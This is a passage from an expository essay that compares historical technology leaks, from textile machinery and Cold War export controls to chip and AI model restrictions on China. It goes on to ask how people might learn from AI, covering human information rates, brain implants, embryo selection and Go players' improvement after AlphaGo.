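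In a 2004 review of the book, the trade economist Douglas Irwin replied that Chang looked only at countries that had succeeded. Many countries that stagnated also had tariffs, so the successes cannot show that tariffs caused the growth. De Long found the same bias in Baumol's sample of rich countries. Irwin's objection weakens the claim that tariffs are the ladder, but it does not change the fact that powerful countries have dictated trade policy to weaker ones.

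Under British rule, Indian mills got no tariff protection, but their owners could buy any machine they liked. Clark describes a 3.5% tariff on imported cloth, which the government charged only to raise revenue. Manchester manufacturers insisted on a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills, to cancel any protection the tariff gave those mills. In nine sample years between 1890 and 1914, Platt Brothers took 66 orders for ring spinning frames from India and 66 from Japan. One order could cover many machines, so the two countries may not have bought equal amounts.

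Japan could not protect its mills either, since its treaties with the Western powers held most tariffs to about 5% until the end of the century. It still gained on Britain, while Indian output per head fell from 21% of the British level in 1860 to 15% in 1913. Access to machines and low tariffs therefore cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Japan's government could choose to tax land, hire engineers and build schools to catch up, while colonial rule left India without such a government. If so, a leader may harm a follower most by taking away its ability to learn.

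### CoCom and the Soviet computer

From 1949 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep a joint list of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without approval. CoCom eventually had seventeen members. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, no treaty bound the members, and the early lists even covered typewriters. By the 1980s the main concern was computers, microelectronics and machine tools with both civilian and military uses.

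The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology in spite of export controls. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal records of the effort. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, by a National Academies panel that reviewed American intelligence in 1987, summarises them. Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries, about half the total. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items they acquired were under Western export controls. The panel warned that officials may have exaggerated their success to please their superiors.

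Spying was the most important channel, and export controls do not stop it. Traders also diverted goods through third countries. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, reportedly ran more than 75 firms at one point, and in 1983 he tried to move seven large American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa. Some firms in member countries also broke the rules. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and their controls in 1983 and 1984. Soviet factories used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines much harder to track.

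These successes did not close the gap. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Soviet engineers copied many American microprocessors and adapted the designs to their own factories, but each copy appeared four to seven years after the original. In microprocessors overall, the Soviet Union was four to six years behind. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, so that lag meant roughly a quarter to an eighth as many transistors.

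A country can have a chip without knowing how to mass-produce it. The 1987 panel thought reverse engineering was mostly unproductive for dense semiconductors, because making them depends more on the manufacturing process than on anything visible in the device. Even American firms with full access to the process needed a lot of time to reproduce a product in their own foreign subsidiaries. The panel was more worried about machines that make other things, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few of them could raise the output of a whole industry.

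But the Soviet Union also struggled when it bought a complete factory. A Japanese firm sold it a plant for plated-wire memory, an early form of computer memory, and handed the plant over in December 1976, the same year the firm stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* describes a similar problem with 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union. Years later many were unused, and 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

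The CIA analysts attributed the lag almost entirely to conditions in the Soviet Union. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, managers gained nothing by taking risks, and officials feared that computers would loosen their control of information. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* argues on similar grounds that what matters most in the long run is whether the receiving country can absorb a technology, spread it and build on it, in other words, its absorptive capacity. Copying may even have harmed the Soviet Union, because it came to depend on designs that were already out of date when they arrived.

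Some writers give CoCom more credit. Asia Times argues that American leadership and better enforcement kept the Soviet Union from getting technology it needed, so its large electronics centre at Zelenograd fell at least seven years behind. AFSA notes that Soviet diplomats worked hard to get the controls lifted. This shows that Soviet leaders thought the controls hurt them, though they may have been blaming outsiders for failures at home. The plated-wire plant is better evidence of what caused the lag, because the Soviet Union had a whole production line there and the problem remained. I think CoCom probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway.

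In 1990 CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers, which buyers could already get from Taiwan and South Korea. Its members closed it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up, because it no longer had a purpose.

### Chips for China

The current attempt to deny China advanced chipmaking technology began with an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered from the Dutch company ASML in 2018. Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. EUV machines use light of a shorter wavelength than older deep-ultraviolet machines, so they can print much finer patterns. ASML is the only company that sells them. In 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse.

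The United States then widened the policy. In 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chip factories that use American equipment. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on equipment in 2023.

AI chips reached China despite export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Huawei also got chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which apparently believed it was making them for another customer. TSMC stopped supplying that customer in 2024, after analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor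 and found a TSMC chip inside.

Chinese factories meanwhile got more out of the machines they already had. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made without EUV, by exposing the same layer of the chip several times with older machines. This method costs more and ruins more chips. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. By late 2025 SMIC had a better process, which TechInsights placed between TSMC's 2018 and 2020 generations, a lag of five to seven years.

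The lag was not much shorter before the controls. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, four or five years after the leaders. The controls have therefore not stopped China from competing, but SMIC has not caught up in the past six years either. Nobody can know how far it would have got with EUV machines. In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind, but ASML makes the machines and so has an interest in how important they seem.

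The controls have had a larger effect on quantity. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and forecast that the share would fall. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Yet Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A country can be years behind in the machinery for making chips but only months behind in what it builds with them. Chinese companies managed this because they could still buy, rent or smuggle some foreign chips and could use the available ones more efficiently.

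#### The machine that has not leaked

Denial has lasted longest for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make advanced chips. By the end of 2025, none had reached mainland China. Each machine weighs well over a hundred tonnes and has around a hundred thousand parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes to the necessary precision. Buyers depend on engineers from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, for maintenance, so nobody could secretly ship a machine out of a customer's factory and run it.

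Engineers who know how to build an EUV machine are easier to move than the machine itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Its builders included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and recruits received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to produce one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The report relies on unnamed sources. If they are right, denying China the machines will have delayed it by about a decade, and engineers will have carried the knowledge out with them, as workers did from Arkwright's mills.

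#### Sellers against the policy

American policy has loosened since 2025, partly for the reason Gladstone gave. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure, saying that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% and that Chinese competitors had grown while the ban protected them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and the government was to take a quarter of the revenue. China still could not buy the newest Nvidia chips or the EUV machines.

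Supporters of the controls answer that China would try to replace Nvidia whatever Washington did, so selling it chips in the meantime only helps its AI companies. Belgium's machine industry grew because customers could not buy from Britain, but China had been subsidising its own chipmakers for years before 2019, so the analogy is weaker than Huang suggested.

### Rivals a few months behind

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some companies publish their weights, but most leading American companies keep theirs secret and sell access through a website or program.

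This form of denial has produced the shortest delays. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. It found that between 2023 and 2025 the best model with published weights matched the best closed model about three months after its release. It puts the 2026 lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

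These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage. Epoch counts from public release, and a company may have used a model internally for months by then. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which would make a follower look closer than it is. Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability. If ability on some measure doubled every four months, a follower four months behind would have half the leader's ability.

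Withheld AI models have spread in several ways. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. That August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

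Rivals have also worked out methods for themselves. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, together with a paper on how it had trained the model.

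Companies complain that rivals also learn from them directly, by distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek. The false accounts served the same purpose as Mueller's 75 firms.

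Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the firms it accused and has lobbied for strict chip controls. Distillation also appears to explain only part of the followers' progress. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and about 13 million to MiniMax, though DeepSeek was the better-known developer of advanced models. A follower also has to train a capable model of its own before the answers are much use to it.

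Companies have tried to shut this channel. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control wherever they were based. Some companies also offer their models' most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, only to selected customers. That may work better, because a few hundred customers are easier to watch than millions of accounts, but the company loses sales, and some of them will go to rivals that sell more freely.

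### What makes a secret leak

The delays in these cases range from months to decades, and seem to depend on how many people and firms hold the knowledge and what a follower can learn from a sample.

| Technology | Who held the knowledge | What a sample revealed | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Thousands of workers and mechanics | The design, to an experienced mechanic | 4–21 years to first use |
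| Soviet-bloc computers | Firms in many allied countries | The design, but not how to make it in quantity | 3 to over 10 years behind |
| EUV machines | One seller and its specialised suppliers | No sample available | No working Chinese machine after 6 years |
| AI models | A few companies and their staff | Answers that a rival can train on | 3–7 months behind |

Four cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and they differ in other ways. For example, the frontier moves much faster in AI than it did in cotton spinning, which shortens every lag measured in time.

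When many people know how a technology works, it is likely to leak, because only one of them has to talk. To prevent this, Britain would have had to watch every spinner who boarded a ship. Export controls are also easier when there are few suppliers. Because ASML has a monopoly, the Dutch government can block exports of its machines alone, whereas CoCom needed seventeen governments to agree and could not block computers from Taiwan. But a small number of holders does not guarantee secrecy. Only a few companies lead in AI, and others have repeatedly matched them within months.

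Competition between sellers works against efforts to withhold technology, even when every seller obeys the law. A customer refused by one seller buys from a rival, and the order pays for the rival's next improvement. British machine makers, European exporters to the Soviet bloc and Nvidia also pressed their own governments to loosen restrictions. Because such restrictions cost domestic firms money every year, they need continuing political support.

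People who move to a rival have brought know-how that documents could not convey. Slater got Brown's useless machines running, and American dye makers needed German chemists before they could use German patents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems for the benefit of China. Employees who move legally between AI companies probably transfer far more knowledge in total than thieves do. Skilled people become less necessary once machines or drawings contain the skill. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, observes that British policymakers were slow to notice this shift.

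Reverse engineering depends on what the follower can already do. Moody could build from Lowell's drawings, but Soviet factories couldn't match chips they had in hand. AI is unusual because any answers a company sells can also be used to train a competitor's model, whereas a Manchester mill could sell cloth for decades without showing anybody how its machines worked.

All these leaders were organisations of people, some of whom could resign or be bribed or persuaded, which would not be true of an AI system that kept its own secrets. The followers in the last case were not ordinary people. When LLaMA's weights leaked, thousands of programmers gained a model to run, but none of them learned to do what the model did. Leaks between AI companies make it more likely that people will have access to powerful AI, but to become more capable without it, people have to learn something from it.

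## By what routes could AI's abilities pass to people?

Most of the knowledge that has moved between people and AI so far went from people to machines. Developers train a language model by making it predict the next word in a large collection of human writing and adjusting its weights a little after each mistake. To predict well across textbooks, court rulings and computer code, the model has to pick up much of what their writers knew. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, puts the training text of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, at roughly 18 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, averaging about three quarters of a word in English. An adult reads about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a survey of research on language and perception. At that rate, reading the training text would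 take more than 100,000 years without a break.

Developers also hired people to teach the models directly. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a text predictor into an assistant with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts.

AI was the follower when it learned from people, and few countries catching up with a leader have had such easy access to the leader's knowledge. People had already written down most of what they knew about science, law and programming, and much of it was free online. Hardly anybody tried to withhold it until models had been trained on it. The New York Times, for example, did not sue OpenAI over the use of its articles until December 2023.

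The models learned much less of what people had never written down. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that by the age of four a child's eyes have received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, roughly fifty times as much data as the largest collections of training text contain. This may be one reason AI has been slower to master physical work than office work. Japanese mills had similar trouble learning what British manuals left out.

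In some fields AI no longer needs to learn from people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in games between people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a country near the frontier has to switch from copying to inventing, and AI made that switch in Go in less than two years.

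So knowledge can pass from people to something built very differently from them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to pass it from AI back to people. But AI had an advantage that people lack. A developer can train a model once and copy the file, and every copy has all the abilities the original learned, while each person has to learn separately.

### Using AI

The fastest way for people to gain from AI's abilities is to use it, as a country gains from foreign technology by importing machines. An imported machine raises output as soon as it starts, because the knowledge of how to do the work is built into it and the buyer only has to know how to run it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows no Korean can use a translation program to write to a supplier in Korean. Each new version of the program improves the letters but doesn't teach the shopkeeper the language.

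This makes using AI the only kind of diffusion that automatically keeps pace with the frontier. It is limited by how much a person can direct and check. Somebody who types 120 words a minute can give at most 7,200 words of instructions in an hour, or read about 14,000 words of results. A program that writes 50 words a second produces nearly thirteen times as much as that person can read. The person can read a sample, ask another program to check the rest, or trust it unchecked. In each case output rises, but a shrinking share of it depends on the person's own judgement.

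Users also have to pay for AI. A country buys foreign machines with what it earns from exports, and most people would buy AI services with what they earn from work. If AI comes to do that work more cheaply, they may need some other income to keep using it.

A supplier can also cut a country off, but the country keeps the machines it already has. The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution and stopped selling it spare parts afterwards. Iranian mechanics kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others, buying parts on the black market and learning to make the simpler parts themselves.

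Somebody who uses AI through a website loses it as soon as access is cut off. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. Much of the recovery may have come from programmers getting around the block, because the use of tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time. The episode therefore doesn't show how well they would have worked after a month with no access at all. A person who has downloaded a model with published weights is closer to Iran's position, since the model keeps working as long as the computers do but doesn't improve.

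### Learning from AI

To become more capable without relying on AI, people have to absorb its knowledge. AI could explain it to them, and explaining something can take far less time than discovering it. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis needed years of observation and a colleague's death to work out, in 1847, that doctors were carrying disease from the dissecting room to women in childbirth. Telling a doctor to wash his hands takes a few seconds. Similarly, an AI system might run a search that would take people centuries and report the result in a sentence.

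But most knowledge takes longer to explain, and researchers have measured how fast speech conveys information. They count in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared recordings of short texts in 17 languages, read aloud by ten native speakers of each. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, measured by how hard it is to predict from the syllable before. Each syllable carried 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by CNRS, the French national research agency. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly, so all 17 languages conveyed about 39 bits per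 second.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected information rates for many other activities. They count only the differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A good typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second.

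| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 13 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast video game, professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros (world record) | 5 |

The figure for speech is probably too high, because Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while a listener also uses the rest of the sentence. Kamper measured English audiobooks with programs that take in much more context, and got about 28 bits per second with a small program and about 25 with a far larger one from the Qwen2.5 family. Even so, nearly all these estimates lie within a factor of five of 10 bits per second, whereas the eye's light-sensitive cells can send more than a billion.

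The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that this limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* accepts the objection and still applies the limit to language, reading and deliberate choice, which people use to learn from an explanation. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, practising a physical skill beside somebody who has it may teach far more per hour than listening does. Apprentices in cotton mills learned this way, but a program that only writes or talks can't teach like that.

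At these speeds, a person can take in only a small amount of data in a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculate that somebody who memorised at the maximum rate day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A pupil who listened to teachers for 1,000 hours a year over thirteen years would take in at most about 76 megabytes. The published weights of DeepSeek's R1 model take up around 700 gigabytes, and reading them out at 10 bits per second would take nearly 18,000 years.

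People would want to learn an AI's ideas, not its weights, and a count of bits doesn't measure how much an idea is worth. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a short sentence can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a background, because the words only have to refer to what the listener already knows. So experts get more out of each bit than beginners do, and a good teacher can convey more with the same number of bits.

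How much this helps depends on whether AI's results have short explanations, and some human results already lack them. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. It came with about 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they could not check all the computer calculations. Anyone can learn in a minute what Hales proved, but reading the whole proof would use up most of the 4 gigabytes a person can take in over a lifetime. If AI's best work looks like this, people will learn its conclusions without learning why they are true.

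#### Everyone starts from nothing

A child of two engineers is born knowing no engineering. By age 20, an American has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, and someone who wants to do research needs several more years of learning. The time needed is also growing. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that Nobel laureates and other noted inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Jones thinks this is mainly because they had more to learn first.

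Better teaching would shorten training, but the best methods known today do not shorten it by much. In a review of 96 randomised trials of tutoring, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020) found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. AI tutors might do better than human ones (the next section covers experiments on this), but they would have to do far better for students to keep up with a fast-moving frontier. If the frontier grows 20% a year, it reaches more than six times its starting level during a student's ten years of training.

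Dividing the subjects among specialists helps, but the specialists then have to explain what they learned to each other, at the same speed that AI explained it to them.

Limits on how fast people learn did not keep any nation behind, because people in the leading nations had the same limits. A Japanese engineer in 1880 needed about as many years of training as a British one, and both read a manual at about the same speed. Between people and AI, these limits hold back only people.

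### Changing the learner

If people learn too slowly, one option is to change how they learn. In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise, two of which involved enhancing people. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biology might improve the brain. Vinge thought that amplifying people was probably easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Thirty-three years later, AI has advanced much further than any method of amplifying people.

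#### Implants

Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" with AI, since fingers are too slow to keep up with it. Surgeons can now put electrodes into the brain that record activity as a person tries to move or speak, and a computer turns the recordings into text or cursor movements. In 2023 one such implant produced text at 62 words a minute for a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease, though about a quarter of the words were wrong. A year later another team reported more than 97% of words correct for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words a minute. People usually give talks at about 160 words a minute. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had moved a cursor to targets at 8 bits per second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

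These are large gains for people who could not otherwise communicate, but the implants restore part of an ability that other people already have. Zheng and Meister predict that a healthy person with an implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would do just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not part of their study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted the value of sending data to the brain faster. He argued that the retina already sends it nearly ten million bits per second, so the slow step must be making sense of the data.

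Jiang is a little more cautious. All the measured rates come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might form plans or meanings faster than the body can express them, though experiments have yet to determine how fast. Nobody knows why people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, so we can't rule out that engineering will change this. But Jiang expects the gains to shrink as implants record from more neurons, because a person still has to form an intention and confirm it before the machine can act.

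Writing skills into the brain is harder still. In Jiang's example, one pianist's pattern of brain activity would be useful to somebody else only if it also matched that person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written in. The closest human evidence is on memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus with patterns computed from a patient's own recordings improved short-term memory by about 35% on one laboratory task. The study involved a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. The stimulation helped them keep what they had just seen but didn't teach them anything new.

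#### Selecting embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. Laboratories can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait, such as height or performance on intelligence tests. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is roughly

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}.$$

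Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the score predicts, and the formula halves it because siblings differ genetically about half as much as strangers do. The term $e_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and only 2.51 for a hundred, so extra embryos soon add little.

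*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores of that time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Even the best possible score would give modest gains. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed a score that captured all the relevant genetic variation, which is about half the total variation in IQ ($R^2 = 0.5$). With that score, choosing one embryo in ten would add about 11.5 points, and choosing one in a hundred would add about 19.

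In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling couples to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula, that requires a score that predicts about 13% of the variation in IQ. Scores usually predict less accurately between siblings than between strangers, because they partly reflect family background. No study has yet followed children chosen this way to measure their intelligence, and a child born in 2026 will finish university in the late 2040s.

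Much larger gains depend on a technique that does not exist for people. Shulman and Bostrom suggested making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the selected embryos, combining these into new embryos, and selecting again. They estimated that ten rounds could raise IQ by at most 130 points, to a level nobody has tested. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown in a dish. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes and could not have become healthy children.

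#### Drugs and diet

Drugs work at once, but their effects are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments in which healthy adults took a single dose of a stimulant before a cognitive test. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, raised scores by about 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, raised them by about 0.12, and amphetamine had no measurable effect. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers these drugs and then a harder puzzle, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. The volunteers tried harder and for longer, but they made less progress with each move.

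Nations have improved people's ability to learn on a large scale, mostly by curing deficiencies. The United States began adding iodine to salt in 1924, and James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. That is several times the gain measured from any drug in healthy people. The people who gained had lacked a nutrient the brain needs, so a population that already eats well can't repeat the gain.

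#### Emulating a brain

The most radical proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). An emulated person could think faster than a living one and could be copied, so emulation would remove the two human disadvantages that matter most in learning from AI.

So far biologists have mapped only fragments of the human brain. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The data took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, and a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. The same year, other researchers published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, about 139,000 neurons. A simple simulation built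 on it correctly predicted which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

#### Who would get it

If any of these methods worked well, it might close the gap only for those who could pay. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a future in which the wealthiest people buy enhancements and become superhumanly intelligent, according to a summary by the Darden School of Business. Everyone else would then compete with these far more productive people for scarce resources. The gap between people and AI would become a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people, and it might last as long as the gap between Britain and Mali has. But governments could pay for enhancement as they pay for schools, and a pill or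 an embryo test would cost much less than thirteen years of teaching.

### What a country can replace

Nations caught up mainly by using foreign machines and learning from foreigners. They could do both quickly because very little in a country is permanent. When a machine wears out after twenty years, a newer one replaces it. Institutions change too, as when Japan abolished its feudal domains in 1871 and replaced its land tax in 1873.

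A country's skills can change within a generation as old workers retire and young ones replace them. The average South Korean over 15 had about four years of schooling in 1960 and nearly twelve in 2010. The average rose mainly because children stayed in school longer than their parents had, since few adults who had left early went back.

A brain allows much less of this. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2006) dated neurons from the human cortex using the extra radioactive carbon that nuclear tests released in the 1950s and 1960s, and found that the neurons were as old as the people they came from. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but people can't replace their brains with newer ones, and a child born today has much the same kind of brain as one born in 1868. South Korea gained eight years of schooling per person because its children had been leaving school early. A country where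 most people already study into their twenties can add at most a few more years before they have little working life left to use what they learned.

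## Have people caught up where machines already outperform them?

Board games give the clearest evidence on whether people can learn from stronger machines. Programs passed the best chess players about twenty years ago and the best Go players ten years ago, and players have kept records of millions of games from before and after. People may play better than they used to without getting any closer to the programs' level.

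### Go players after AlphaGo

Free programs similar in design to AlphaGo came out within about a year of its win over Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used one such program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the human move and after the move it would have chosen. If the human move left a 52% chance and KataGo's a 55% chance, the human move scored 97 out of 100.

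The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Allowing for differences between players and stages of the game, ordinary moves were better by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance after superhuman programs arrived. Each side plays 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who improved this much would gain roughly 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. That estimate is probably too high for games between people, because KataGo learned to estimate winning chances by playing against itself, and people lose leads that it would keep.

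Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. For decades this move had come later as the stock of recorded games grew, but after 2016 it came earlier again. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse.

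Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the moves the programs recommend. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence new to the records, so nobody could have learned the right answer in advance. Players also gave better replies just after an opponent had departed from the program's line. Pure copying is therefore unlikely, but the tests don't show that players understand why their new moves are good. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which a player could also have seen while studying.

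Access to Go programs seems to have mattered more than the shock of AlphaGo's victory. A study by Choi and colleagues, which Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarise in *Computers and chess masters*, found that the quality of play stayed level until the first free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. Professionals had been able to replay AlphaGo's games since 2016, but *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that watching an AI's moves helps little, while seeing its reasoning helps more. A free program can show a player its estimate for each possible move and the continuation it predicts.

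Bilalić and colleagues describe a more direct test, a study of South Korean Go players who were in the army when the programs came out and could not use them. These conscripts did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The comparison rules out causes that would have affected all professionals, such as better training methods, though the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

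Go players have copied AI to some extent. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. But Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption to openings. This does not contradict Shin and colleagues, because Beheim measured openings by their first two moves, and most of the improvement could have come later.

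### Chess players and their engines

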